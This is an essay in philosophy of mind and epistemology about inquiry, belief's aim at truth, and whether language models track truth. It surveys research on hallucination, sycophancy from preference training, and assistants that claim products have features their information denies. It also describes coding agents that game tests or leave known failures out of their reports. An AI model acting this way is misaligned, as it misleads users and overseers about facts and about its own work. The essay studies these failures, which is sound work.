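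Woodard and Falbo give a general account of how someone can sensibly inquire into what she already knows. A person can know something and still be in a less than ideal position with respect to it, for example because she isn't certain. If inquiry is about improving one's position, it can make sense for her to inquire further.

Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, illustrates what inquiry can add to knowledge with the example of Florian, who has weighed out 24 grams of coffee on his best scale and starts to wonder whether the scale still works. It would be silly for him to reason that the scale is right because it reads 24 grams and the beans weigh 24 grams. He should use his backup scale, even though he trusts it less, because it might give a different reading if the main scale were broken. Comparing the main scale's reading with itself would never reveal a discrepancy. Weatherson, following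 Guido Melchior, thinks that people who check something want their belief to track the truth, so that they wouldn't hold it if it were false. On most accounts of knowledge, one can know something without tracking it in every respect. An inquirer may therefore have a good reason to set aside part of what she knows and see whether she gets the same answer without it.

Other reasons for checking have less to do with the particular belief. Someone may make it a rule to check the door every time she locks it, because she can't always tell when her memory is good enough. Weatherson also describes an inspector who returns for a random check of a business he inspected a few days ago. He knows everything is in order, but random checks are part of his job.

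Friedman can answer some of these cases with a distinction she draws in *Zetetic Epistemology*. If her mother badly wants her to look for evidence about something, that is a reason to look, but it may not be a reason to be curious. The inspector could likewise have a good reason to gather evidence without treating the question as open. His visit would then not be an exception to her norm, because he isn't inquiring in her sense.

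Flamini offers another defense on her behalf. Falbo and Woodard both accept that a person can seek to confirm *that* something is true without asking *whether* it is. If the colleague asked Fatima whether she was still trying to work out which kidney to remove, she could say no, she was only making sure. But this defense achieves little, because whatever we call her request, she is gathering evidence that could overturn something she knows. If the colleague said it was the kidney on the right, Fatima would stop and go back to the file. If she would have ignored that answer, she wasn't checking.

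The search for understanding is a harder case. Someone may believe, on a trusted friend's word, that eating meat is wrong, and still want to understand why. Weatherson thinks she would investigate just as an undecided person would, since both would go through the same arguments. Likewise, a mathematician who knows that a theorem is true may prove it again another way. Friedman could reply that the mathematician has a new question, such as why the theorem holds or which assumptions it needs. That reply is plausible for the theorem but less so for eating meat, because the question of why it is wrong is hard to separate from the question of whether it is.

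People can also lose access to what they know. In a case by Avery Archer, Lisa knows that Marie Curie was born in 1867, but she panics near the end of an open-book exam and starts leafing through the textbook. Friedman allows that a person can believe an answer in one part of the mind and suspend judgment in another. Lee (2023), in *Belief and Settledness*, objects to Friedman's norm by distinguishing stored beliefs from beliefs presently in mind. Lee argues that the norm is implausible for stored beliefs, as Lisa's case suggests. Lee also thinks it isn't a norm at all for beliefs presently in mind, because people who inquire into a question don't have such a belief about its answer, so the norm has nothing to forbid.

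Flamini's own example counts against both of them. Jana is a convinced atheist who finds the problem of God's existence thrilling. She believes that no proof of God's existence works, but she admits she could be wrong and is curious whether she can find one that does. Whenever she meets a new argument, she assumes that it contains a mistake and looks for it. She relies on her belief throughout, but she might find no mistake, so the result could still surprise her. A critic could say that Jana can't fully believe there is no proof if she takes seriously the possibility that there is one. Flamini answers that he fully believes there is a computer in front of him, while admitting that a demon might be deceiving him.

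These cases count strongly against the norm as a general rule, but Friedman is right that something usually goes wrong when people investigate what they already know. Weatherson considers a surgeon who checks a patient's notes for the seventeenth time in seventeen minutes. The first check guarded against a slip of memory, but by the seventeenth the remaining risk is too small to matter. So a person can inquire into what she knows as long as she has something to gain. A machine that is already confident of an answer could also inquire into it, if it looked for evidence that might prove it wrong.

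### What inquirers are after

Philosophers disagree about what counts as success in inquiry. The simplest proposal is true belief. But suppose the doctor flips a coin to decide between the water and the livestock, and happens to get the right answer. Even if she could bring herself to believe it, she wouldn't have finished her investigation. Plato makes a related point near the end of the *Meno*, where he says that a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets a traveler there as well as knowledge would, but that people tend to lose true opinions unless something secures them.

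Christoph Kelp holds that inquiry aims at knowledge. He compares it to chess, as Falbo (2023) explains in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* A player who isn't trying to checkmate anyone isn't really playing, just as a detective who holds a magnifying glass to a wall without trying to find anything out isn't really inquiring. On this view, a doctor who arrives at a true belief by flipping a coin fails in her inquiry because she still lacks knowledge.

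Fatima's case is the obvious problem for Kelp, because if inquiry aims at knowledge, hers was over before she spoke to her colleague. Beddor (2024), in *Inquiry beyond knowledge*, generalizes the problem. Most philosophers think that one can know something without being absolutely certain of it. Beddor argues that this is hard to reconcile with the view that inquiry aims at knowledge, and he rejects that view. He thinks inquiry aims to make one's credences as valuable as possible from the standpoint of knowledge and truth.

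Understanding is another candidate, and some inquirers clearly want it, but not every inquiry requires it. Someone who knows that Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo may want to know why it happened there. But a person looking for her keys wants to know where they are, and may not care how they got there.

Falbo, Woodard and Archer defend the broadest view, that inquiry aims to improve one's position with respect to a question. The improvement can be knowledge, understanding, greater certainty or better tracking, so this view covers both the keys and the kidney examples. Its weakness is that it gives little guidance on when an inquiry has succeeded. If the doctor rules out one of forty possible causes, she has improved her position but would hardly say she had found what she was looking for. Friedman, in *The aim of inquiry?* (2023), doubts that inquiry has a single built-in aim.

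The improvement view is the most useful one for thinking about machines because we can check whether a language model's answers become more accurate and better supported as it investigates, without settling the dispute over whether it can know anything. The view lacks a standard for when an inquiry has succeeded, but the question itself can provide one. The doctor has succeeded when she has a well-supported answer to what she asked, and any improvement short of that counts as progress.

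### When good inquiry means ignoring evidence

Inquiry also has its own norms, which can seem to conflict with the norms of belief. Friedman's main example is her count of the windows, which takes an hour of concentration outside Grand Central Station. In that hour she could learn a great deal about the people, cars and conversations around her and work out many consequences of what she already knows, but doing so would make her lose count.

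Two plausible norms apply to her. The norm of inquiry requires anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question to take the necessary means. The norm of belief permits anyone with excellent evidence for a claim to form a belief in it. Suppose she now has excellent evidence that a passing man is wearing a red hat, but can't take it in without losing count. The conflict then follows in four steps:

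1. By the norm of inquiry, she ought to keep counting.
2. She can't keep counting and also form the belief about the hat.
3. If someone ought to do one thing and can't do another along with it, she isn't permitted to do the other. So she isn't permitted to form the belief.
4. By the norm of belief, she is permitted to form it.

If both norms belong to epistemology, then epistemology is inconsistent. Friedman resolves this by giving up the blanket permission to believe what the evidence supports. She admits that, on her view, if the counter learns about the hat, the counter gains knowledge but also makes a specifically epistemic mistake.

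Thorstad, in *Inquiry and the epistemic*, thinks that the two norms apply to different things, one to the inquiry and the other to the belief it produces. Looking at the hat is bad inquiry, but the resulting belief is rational. He compares this to a woman who flips a coin to decide whether to save a drowning child, and saves him because it lands heads. It is consistent to say that her intention was right and that she reached it in a terrible way.

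Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, instead changes the norm of belief so that it applies only if a person takes a stance on the matter. Evidence about the hat determines what the counter should believe if she considers the question, but it neither requires nor permits her to consider it. If she forms the belief, she may keep it. Similarly, a student who takes a photograph during an exam breaks the rule against using phones, but doesn't break it again by keeping the photograph.

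Falbo denies that the norm of inquiry is epistemic. A cook who wants to make a good dinner has a reason to go to the store, but nobody thinks shopping has special gastronomic norms. The cook and the person counting things to answer a question are both doing what serves their goals, which is ordinary practical rationality. If the norm were epistemic, as Sophie Horowitz has pointed out, epistemology would tell hungry inquirers to eat a sandwich. Friedman answers that it would be odd for epistemology to advise people on what to do with information that happens to reach them, but not on how to get the information they need.

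Falbo also has a stronger argument, about beliefs that help inquiry despite the evidence against them. A self-conscious scientist might do better experiments if he believed everyone in the laboratory adored him. If all epistemic norms were norms of inquiry, it would be hard to say what was wrong with his belief. This is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of norm, and Thorstad's view does so without changing either.

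Friedman notes that the conflict depends partly on human limits, and that a creature that could record and process far more information might count the windows while taking in the whole street. A machine might be able to do this, but it would still have to go to the back of the building if it couldn't see it from where it was.

### A being with every answer

In 1778 the German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the constant drive to seek it, on the condition that the seeker would err forever. Lessing said he would humbly choose the left, because pure truth is for God alone. He thought a person's worth lies in the honest effort to reach the truth, and that possessing it makes people lazy and proud.

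Lessing's choice of the search over the truth itself is rather strange for an inquirer. If a doctor who wanted to know the cause of a disease turned down the answer so that she could keep looking, we would doubt that she had ever wanted it, and her patients could reasonably object. The choice makes more sense as a claim about character. If two people hold the same true belief, but one worked it out and the other repeats what his neighbors say, many people would admire only the first for it.

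Paulson (2023) raises a similar question without God by imagining a "true belief machine" that puts true beliefs directly into its user's mind. If the machine gave the doctor only the belief that a mold in the stored grain causes the disease, she couldn't explain why to her colleagues or tell whether the machine had made a mistake. She would have to investigate to do either. If the machine also supplied the evidence and the explanation, she would lack nothing with regard to this disease. But when the next disease appeared, she would need either the machine or the ability to find things out.

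A being that had every answer, with every explanation and complete certainty, would be unable to inquire because it would have nothing to gain, but it would be no worse off with regard to truth. So seeking truth isn't better than having it. A being needs to seek truth when its answers are incomplete or may be wrong, which is true of every person and every language model.

### Conditions for inquiring

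None of these philosophers proposes a test for machines, but their arguments suggest what one should require. An inquirer doesn't have to be ignorant of the answer, to be neutral about it or to have thought of the question itself. A system, human or not, inquires into a question if it meets the following conditions:

1. **It has a question.** It represents the question in a way that lets it tell what would count as an answer.
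2. **The question is open for it.** It may already believe an answer, but it has something to gain, and some possible findings would change its mind.
3. **It acts to get the question answered.** It chooses its steps because they bear on the question, and it would choose others if the question were different.
4. **It learns from what it finds.** Its findings affect both its answer and what it does next.
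5. **It is after the answer.** Its efforts are directed at finding out, and not only at appearing to investigate. It would carry on if nobody were watching, and it would accept a well-supported answer from someone else.

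## What it is to have truth as an aim

An inquirer aims to find the answer, but it is hard to say what having that aim would mean for a machine. The doctor tests the water because she wants to know what is making people ill, and it is unclear whether a language model wants anything. But for about fifty years, philosophers have discussed a weaker way of aiming at truth, which they attribute to beliefs and which may not require wanting anything.

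### The claim that belief aims at truth

In *Deciding to believe* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" for three connected facts. First, beliefs, unlike habits, can be true or false, and a person who recognizes that a belief of hers is false thereby gives it up. Second, to believe that it is raining is to believe that it is true that it is raining. Third, someone who says "I believe it's raining" more or less claims that it is, which Williams connected with Moore's paradox.

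Williams used the idea that belief aims at truth to explain why people can't believe things at will. If someone can't blush at will, that is just a limit on her abilities, and somebody else might manage it. But if she could make herself believe it was raining just by deciding to, she would know that she could have acquired the belief in any weather, so she could hardly take it to represent the weather. Hypnosis might produce a belief where deciding can't. Williams imagined a father whose son has almost certainly drowned and who wants to believe that his son is alive. Hypnosis can't help the father if he really wants his son to be alive. It might help if he only wants relief from his misery, but he would then have to keep getting rid of evidence to protect the belief.

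Aiming at truth in this sense requires much less than seeking it. Someone who overhears the ending of a film believes it at once, even if she would rather not have known. Her belief responds to evidence, but she wasn't inquiring. Williams made the related point that although every belief would ideally be true, the ideal is not for everyone to believe every truth. So a doctor could have only true beliefs about whatever she happened to come across and never find out what causes a particular disease.

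Williams also discussed a machine that gathers information through sensors, makes something like inferences and prints out statements. He called its internal states "B-states" and denied that they were beliefs, because there was a direct route from the state to the printout. The machine could break down, but it couldn't lie or deliberately keep quiet. He was still willing to say that it *knew* things, such as when a plane leaves. He pointed out that in ordinary life we mostly ask who knows something because we need a reliable source, and the machine could be one. On this view, it takes less for a machine to know something than to believe it, whereas the traditional definition treats knowledge as belief that meets further conditions.

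A language model has no such direct route. It can play a character, argue an assigned side, or withhold information on instruction, so what it writes can differ from what it would otherwise give as the truth. Williams would also have required a will behind the difference, and it is debatable whether a model has one. Still, a model comes closer to meeting his condition for belief than his own machine did. The same flexibility makes it a worse source, since a reader can't assume that its output reflects its internal state.

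### A standard and a mechanism

Beliefs, suppositions and fantasies all represent things as being so, and later philosophers appealed to the aim of truth to explain how beliefs differ from the other two. *The Aim of Belief*, a survey of the debate in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two main interpretations of this aim. On the normative interpretation, the aim is a standard by which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. On the teleological interpretation, truth is a goal, and something in the believer forms, keeps and drops beliefs in order to achieve it.

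Ralph Wedgwood defends the normative interpretation. He argues that beliefs don't literally aim at anything, so their "aim" must be a metaphor for the standard that beliefs should be true. He compares this standard to the rules of chess. Pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only if the rules of chess apply to it. Similarly, a state counts as a belief only if it would be a mistake for it to be false. This distinguishes belief from imagination, since someone can imagine black snow without making a mistake.

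David Velleman gave the best-known teleological account. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, explains that on his view, believing something means regarding it as true with the aim of doing so only if it is true. A person can have this aim in two ways. She may intend to get the matter right, as when she deliberately weighs the evidence. Or part of her mind may regulate her beliefs for truth without any intention on her part, because natural selection or education designed it to. Velleman needed the second possibility because people form most beliefs automatically. When the doctor sees a dead sheep, for example, she believes it is dead without first forming an intention to believe only what is true. A machine might have the aim in this second way if its training produced a suitable mechanism.

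Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, argue that belief involves both a standard and a mechanism. Their main evidence is a feature of deliberation they call transparency. When the American president said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, a listener who wondered whether to believe him could answer that question only by asking whether Iraq had the weapons. Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, had stressed that people move from the first question to the second without first reminding themselves that it is good to believe the truth. Supposition is different, since we can settle whether Iraq had the weapons without settling whether to suppose, for the sake of argument, that it did.

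Shah and Velleman think a mechanism alone can't explain transparency. People sometimes believe things through wishful thinking, so the mechanism must be loose enough to let wishes influence belief. But when someone explicitly asks herself what to believe, her wishes no longer seem to count as reasons. A strict mechanism would explain that, but it would also imply that wishful beliefs aren't beliefs. Shah and Velleman conclude that the mechanism is loose, and that people apply a strict standard whenever they use the concept of belief.

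*Transparency belongs to action, not to belief* objects that if transparency occurs only in deliberation, it doesn't count against explaining belief itself by a goal. Steglich-Petersen (2014) drops the assumption that such deliberation must be framed by the concept of belief, and thinks weaker versions of the truth aim then become more plausible. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that belief has a standard of its own. He thinks that if somebody ought to believe the truth about something, that is because of moral value, personal value or something else that applies to much besides belief.

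The standard of truth does little to show whether a machine aims at truth. People hold a printed timetable to a standard of truth without thinking that it aims at anything, so being held to one is not enough. Wedgwood's standard is supposed to apply to a state because the state is a belief, whatever anyone wants to use it for, so we would have to know that a machine had beliefs before we could apply it. If the machine is to apply the standard to itself, as Shah and Velleman's deliberating listener does, it also needs the concept of belief.

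The mechanism is more useful, because researchers can test whether something in a machine responds to signs of truth. It also doesn't have to work perfectly. The philosopher Rosen objected to Velleman that education or evolution may have disposed people to overestimate their own popularity. Velleman answered that a distorting mechanism can influence a belief as long as a truth-seeking one also governs it. A model that sometimes flatters its users could likewise aim at truth, though imperfectly.

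But such a mechanism may not be enough for belief. In another of Rosen's examples, a history teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student imagines only what is true, but he is imagining and not believing. A language model that writes a carefully researched historical novel might be in a similar position.

David Owens objected to teleological accounts by comparing beliefs with guesses. A quiz contestant's guess aims at truth, but she can weigh that aim against others and decide when to stop thinking and answer. She doesn't have this control over her beliefs. If someone offers her a large reward for believing that it isn't sunny, she may try to bring the belief about, but she can't weigh the money against the blue sky when she considers whether it is sunny. Shah and Velleman have replied that a guess is an act and a belief is a state, so we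 should expect to control them differently.

The same distinction applies to chatbots. An answer is an act, and it can serve several aims at once, such as being correct, polite and short. So a polite answer doesn't show that the state behind it is insensitive to truth.

### Aims that don't presuppose consciousness

Philosophers and engineers have explained aims in terms of feedback, past selection or interpretation. None of these accounts involves consciousness, though some people think that real aiming also requires feeling or having something at stake.

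The feedback account of purpose came out of the Second World War. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device failed, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes a system that receives signals from its goal and corrects its behavior according to the remaining gap between its present state and that goal. A target-seeking torpedo works this way, but a clock doesn't, because its orderly movement isn't directed at any final condition.

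They contrasted the torpedo with a snake that strikes at a frog too fast to use new information about the frog to correct its movement. They also noted that feedback can make a machine overcorrect, so that it swings further off each time and misses its target, much as a patient with damage to the cerebellum spills a glass of water while lifting it to his mouth.

Aiming at truth requires feedback that corrects a system's own representation of the world. A thermostat uses feedback to change the room when it is too cold, rather than to correct its reading. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to change. A clock that resets itself by a radio signal has the direction of fit that truth requires, because it corrects its own reading. A language model answering from memory gets no new signal from the facts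 while it writes. If it can use a search engine or run a program, it can get such signals and use them to correct its answer.

But inquirers rarely get direct feedback on whether their beliefs are true. The doctor gets test results, which may mislead her. A coding agent learns whether its program passed its tests, and it may revise the program until the tests pass even though the program is still wrong, in which case the feedback has directed it toward passing the tests.

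Ruth Millikan explained aims by past selection. Roughly, a thing's function is the effect that helped earlier things of its kind survive or get copied. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. Something can have a function that it seldom performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, though most never reach one. A system could therefore have the function of getting things right and still often get them wrong.

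Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could distinguish such a mistake from other failures. Suppose a model reads a sentence with a singular subject and writes a plural verb. Researchers check whether its internal state represented the subject as plural, then change that state to "singular" and see whether the verb becomes singular. If it does, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. The same method could in principle distinguish a model that gives a false answer because it represents the facts wrongly from one that represents them correctly but writes something else.

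Rosen's example of a world that came into existence only 15 years ago is a problem for accounts based on selection. Its inhabitants seem to have beliefs, but nothing designed their minds to find the truth. A defender of these accounts can insist that the inhabitants have no beliefs, but that is hard to accept. For language models the problem is mostly theoretical, because they all have a training history.

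The third account applies Daniel Dennett's interpretationism to goals. We expect a chess program to protect its queen because we suppose that it wants to win, and on this account, if such predictions succeed, winning is its goal. But as Williams pointed out, a man who strides onto a bridge shows that he believes it is safe only if we assume that he doesn't want to fall in the river. Similarly, a model might give a false answer because it aims at truth but has a false belief, or because it has a true belief but aims to please the user. We can't tell which from one answer, so we have to see what the model does across many situations.

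Millière and Buckner report a bolder argument by Cappelen and Dever (2025). It holds that people constantly and reliably identify language models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Whatever justifies us in saying that models answer would then also justify us in attributing beliefs and intentions to them. This doesn't seem to follow, because people also say that a calculator gives the answer, and few of them would conclude that it intends to.

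### Whether the answer follows the fact or the user

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something, call it *p*, if and only if:

1. *p* is true.
2. She believes that *p*.
3. If *p* were false, she would not believe it.
4. If *p* were true in slightly different circumstances, she would still believe it.

Nozick's third and fourth conditions for knowledge require a person's belief to track the truth. He added that we have to hold fixed the method she used to form the belief. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because if he had been ill, looking at him wouldn't have led her to believe he was well.

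Many philosophers reject these conditions as a definition of knowledge. One reason is that the conditions imply someone can know she has hands without knowing that she isn't a bodiless brain receiving false experiences. But they still describe well what it is for a belief to depend on a fact, and they suggest a test for machines.

Suppose a model reads a patient's file and has to say whether the patient has kidney disease. Researchers prepare one file in which the results point clearly to the disease and one in which they point clearly away from it. They test each file twice, once with the user saying they hope for a yes and once with the user saying they hope for a no. If the answer changes with the results but not with the user's hopes, it tracks whether the patient has the disease rather than what the user wants to hear. A model might follow clear results but give way to the user when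 the results are ambiguous, so the researchers should also vary the strength of the evidence.

For the test to work, the user should express a hope rather than an opinion, because a kidney specialist's opinion is evidence that a good inquirer would consider. The model also has to be able to detect the change in the facts. A model that can't look anything up will give the same answer about yesterday's election whoever won, but so would a doctor who hadn't heard the news.

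### A clock, a thermostat, a theorem prover and a language model

The accounts give different verdicts on familiar devices.

| | Feedback | Selected function | Interpretation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | None | Showing the time, which it fails to do | Supposing a goal adds nothing | None |
| Thermostat | Toward a set temperature | Keeping the room at that temperature | Adds little to a description of the switch | Its sensor tracks temperature within limits |
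| Theorem prover | Toward a valid proof, if a checker rejects bad steps | Proving only what follows from the axioms | Helps predict what it will try | Proves no invalid formula, but misses many valid ones |
| Language model | Mostly when it can use tools | Depends on its training | Helps a great deal, but more than one goal may fit | Has to be tested case by case |

A clock that stopped at twelve is right at noon, but it would still show twelve at five past, so it doesn't track the time even when it is right. Its maker built it to show the time, and by that standard it is wrong for most of the day. So a thing can have a truth-directed function, and be judged by a standard of truth, even when nothing in it responds to the truth any longer.

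A thermostat gets the temperature the user wants from a dial and the actual temperature from a sensor, and turning the dial doesn't directly change the sensor's reading. A language model receives the user's hopes and the evidence in the same text, so training has to teach it to treat them differently. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a model's answers follow the user's hopes instead of the evidence, a question that doesn't arise for the sensor.

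The theorem prover is the clearest example of a machine whose output is regulated by truth, though it has no apparent desire for truth. Nozick's third condition doesn't apply to it straightforwardly, because a mathematical truth couldn't have been false. We can instead test it with an invalid formula, which a sound prover will never prove, whatever its user hopes. But it tracks only what follows from its axioms, and it can't check whether they are true. If the axioms contradict each other, it may prove anything.

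A language model covers far more subjects than the prover, but its answers have no comparable guarantee. Some philosophers have concluded that it has no concern for truth.

### The argument that chatbots are indifferent to truth

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (first published in 1986) distinguishes bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to what he thinks is true, because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. For example, a student who pretends to have done the reading doesn't care whether what he says is true or false. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes Frankfurt's view that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise".

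The post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They call bullshit "hard" if the speaker tries to mislead people about what he is up to, and "soft" if he is merely indifferent to the truth. Their main argument is that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whoever or whatever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
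2. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it doesn't.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to them.
4. If it has some, they match what its designers built it to do, which is to produce convincing, humanlike text. So it is indifferent to truth in this case too.
5. Therefore, its output is bullshit.

"ChatGPT is Bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT's output may be "hard" bullshit, meaning speech intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. The paper suggests that selection gives a system something like intentions, and that the process that shaped ChatGPT selected for seeming like a normal human speaker. Treating ChatGPT as trying to pass for a person may also be the best way to predict its behavior, which is Dennett's criterion for attributing intentions. The paper objects to calling ChatGPT's errors "hallucinations" because ChatGPT perceives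 nothing and produces false statements by the same process as true ones.

One objection to the third premise is that only something with a mind can be indifferent. Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider a similar objection, that a rock can't care about truth either, yet nobody calls it a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to perform speech acts. But a talking thermometer also seems to perform speech acts. It has no intentions, yet when it announces a temperature of 20 degrees, the announcement isn't bullshit, because a mechanism ties it to the actual temperature. As Shah and Velleman argue about belief, something can be directed at truth without any intention. The third premise therefore fails unless we add that nothing else ties ChatGPT's output to the truth.

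Whether an AI system has truth as an aim depends on its training, which is also the subject of the fourth premise. Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe that training mainly as learning to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner's warning against the redescription fallacy applies to this step in the argument, and if Mollo and Millière are right, later training can give a model's internal states a truth-directed function. This reply only partly succeeds for preference training, because raters may reward a convincing falsehood, as the fourth premise would lead us to expect. It works better for training on checkable answers, where a persuasive proof with an invalid step gets no reward. If selection for seeming human can give a model something like an intention to seem human, then selection for correct proofs can give it something like an intention to prove things correctly.

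Hicks, Humphries and Slater also doubted that tools would help. They thought a model with access to a database would use it only to make its text more convincing, and they cited GPT-4's trouble phrasing problems for the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha. That evidence is now out of date. Millière and Buckner report that models are increasingly good at competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs.

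Better performance doesn't refute the argument by itself. A good bullshitter says many true things, because the truth is often convincing. To tell whether a system aims at truth or only at convincing people, we need cases where the true answer is less convincing or less welcome than a false one. Suppose a coding agent finds that its program fails on rare inputs, and the user is unlikely to notice. An agent that aims at an accurate report would mention the failure, while one that aims only to convince would leave it out.

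Smolin and Wilder found consistency in the best models' judgments and bets. This counts somewhat against the idea that these models make up whatever sounds right, but it is better evidence that they have beliefs than that they aim at truth.

The fourth premise is thus a claim about particular models and tasks. Whether it is true may differ between a model and its successor. It may even be true of a model when a user shows it his poems but not when the same model is looking for an error in a proof.

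## What training rewards: truth, plausibility or approval

Developers can't directly reward a language model for telling the truth, because nobody has a way to check whether an arbitrary sentence is true. They instead reward something easier to measure, such as a match with the next word of a text, a rater's approval or a pass from an automatic checker. True answers usually earn these rewards, but when a false answer would earn more, training pushes the model toward the false answer.

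### Predicting what people write

If most people who write about a subject share a mistake, a network in pretraining scores best by repeating it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models that imitate text better also imitate its misconceptions better. Those models, such as GPT-3, are long out of date, and developers now do far more training after pretraining. But the result still illustrates what training on prediction alone rewards.

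Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by seeing it in its training text. That text states birthdays confidently, and a model that imitates it well will do the same, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Those answers will nearly always be wrong, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once,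 the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many are missing altogether, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them constantly.

A more general result connects producing true statements with recognizing them. Suppose we take a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the text and half random errors, and count the model as accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then

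error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the probability they have in the text. Both corrections are small for birthdays. So if the model misclassifies 10 percent of the mixture, at least about 20 percent of what it produces will be wrong.

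A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting its training text word for word. But it would then predict new text badly, so pretraining selects against both. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which the mathematics has little to do with truth. A "fact" in that framework is any statement that belongs to the text's distribution, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. A false sentence in Wikipedia would count as a fact. Pretraining therefore rewards truth only to the extent that people write it down, but they write down enough of it to give a base model a great deal of knowledge.

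### How approval can produce sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons in which raters had chosen between two answers. They had GPT-4 describe the answers in terms of 23 features, then worked out which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive. The raters also favored truthful answers, but an answer could still gain by agreeing with a mistaken user.

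Next, developers train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and it picks up the same bias. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It rated a convincing answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

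Finally, developers train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly, which favors any falsehood that the preference model overrates. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the preference model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the picks were sycophantic, compared with 25 percent for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth.

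Raters can reward sycophancy without wanting to be flattered. In one of the experiments, raters without internet access judged answers to somebody else's misconception. They still sometimes chose the sycophantic answer, more often when the misconception was hard, presumably because they couldn't tell that it was wrong and so couldn't penalize the answer for agreeing with it.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for most of the sycophancy observed by researchers. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that optimizing responses to score well with the preference model made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues followed this up by testing three small models whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training.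 They checked whether each copy gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with the user's opinions, and flattered people who asked for personal advice.

After training on sample responses, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in four others. The largest increases came earlier, during training on sample responses. On personal advice, this training raised scores from between 41 and 53 percent in the base models to between roughly 75 and 84 percent. However, the base models gave up correct answers more often than the models at either later stage.

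Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of activations associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. The sets with the highest scores all consisted of sample responses. Yang and colleagues conclude that the developers who select these responses may bear more responsibility for sycophancy than the raters. That seems right for the models they tested, but the largest has only 8 billion weights. The same test would require copies of a model from each stage of training, which the leading companies don't publish.

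### When satisfaction is the reward

Preference training can do much more damage when it rewards a user's immediate satisfaction. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested small models as shopping assistants. The customer wants a certain feature, such as 5G in a phone. The assistant's information about the cheapest product confirms the feature, rules it out or doesn't mention it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8b said the product had the feature, before and after preference training.

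| What the assistant's information indicated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

After the training, the evaluators gave more than 80 percent of the answers the top rating. But the answers had become much less reliable as evidence about the product, because the assistant now usually said the product had the feature, regardless of the information it had.

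Liang and colleagues tested whether the model could no longer identify the facts or had only stopped reporting them. They used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability it assigned to each claim, and compared this with what it told the customer. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the claim. The index is near 0 for a sincere speaker and also for a consistent liar, whose assertions are reliably the opposite of his beliefs. It is near 1 for someone whose assertions are unrelated to his beliefs, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit fairly well.

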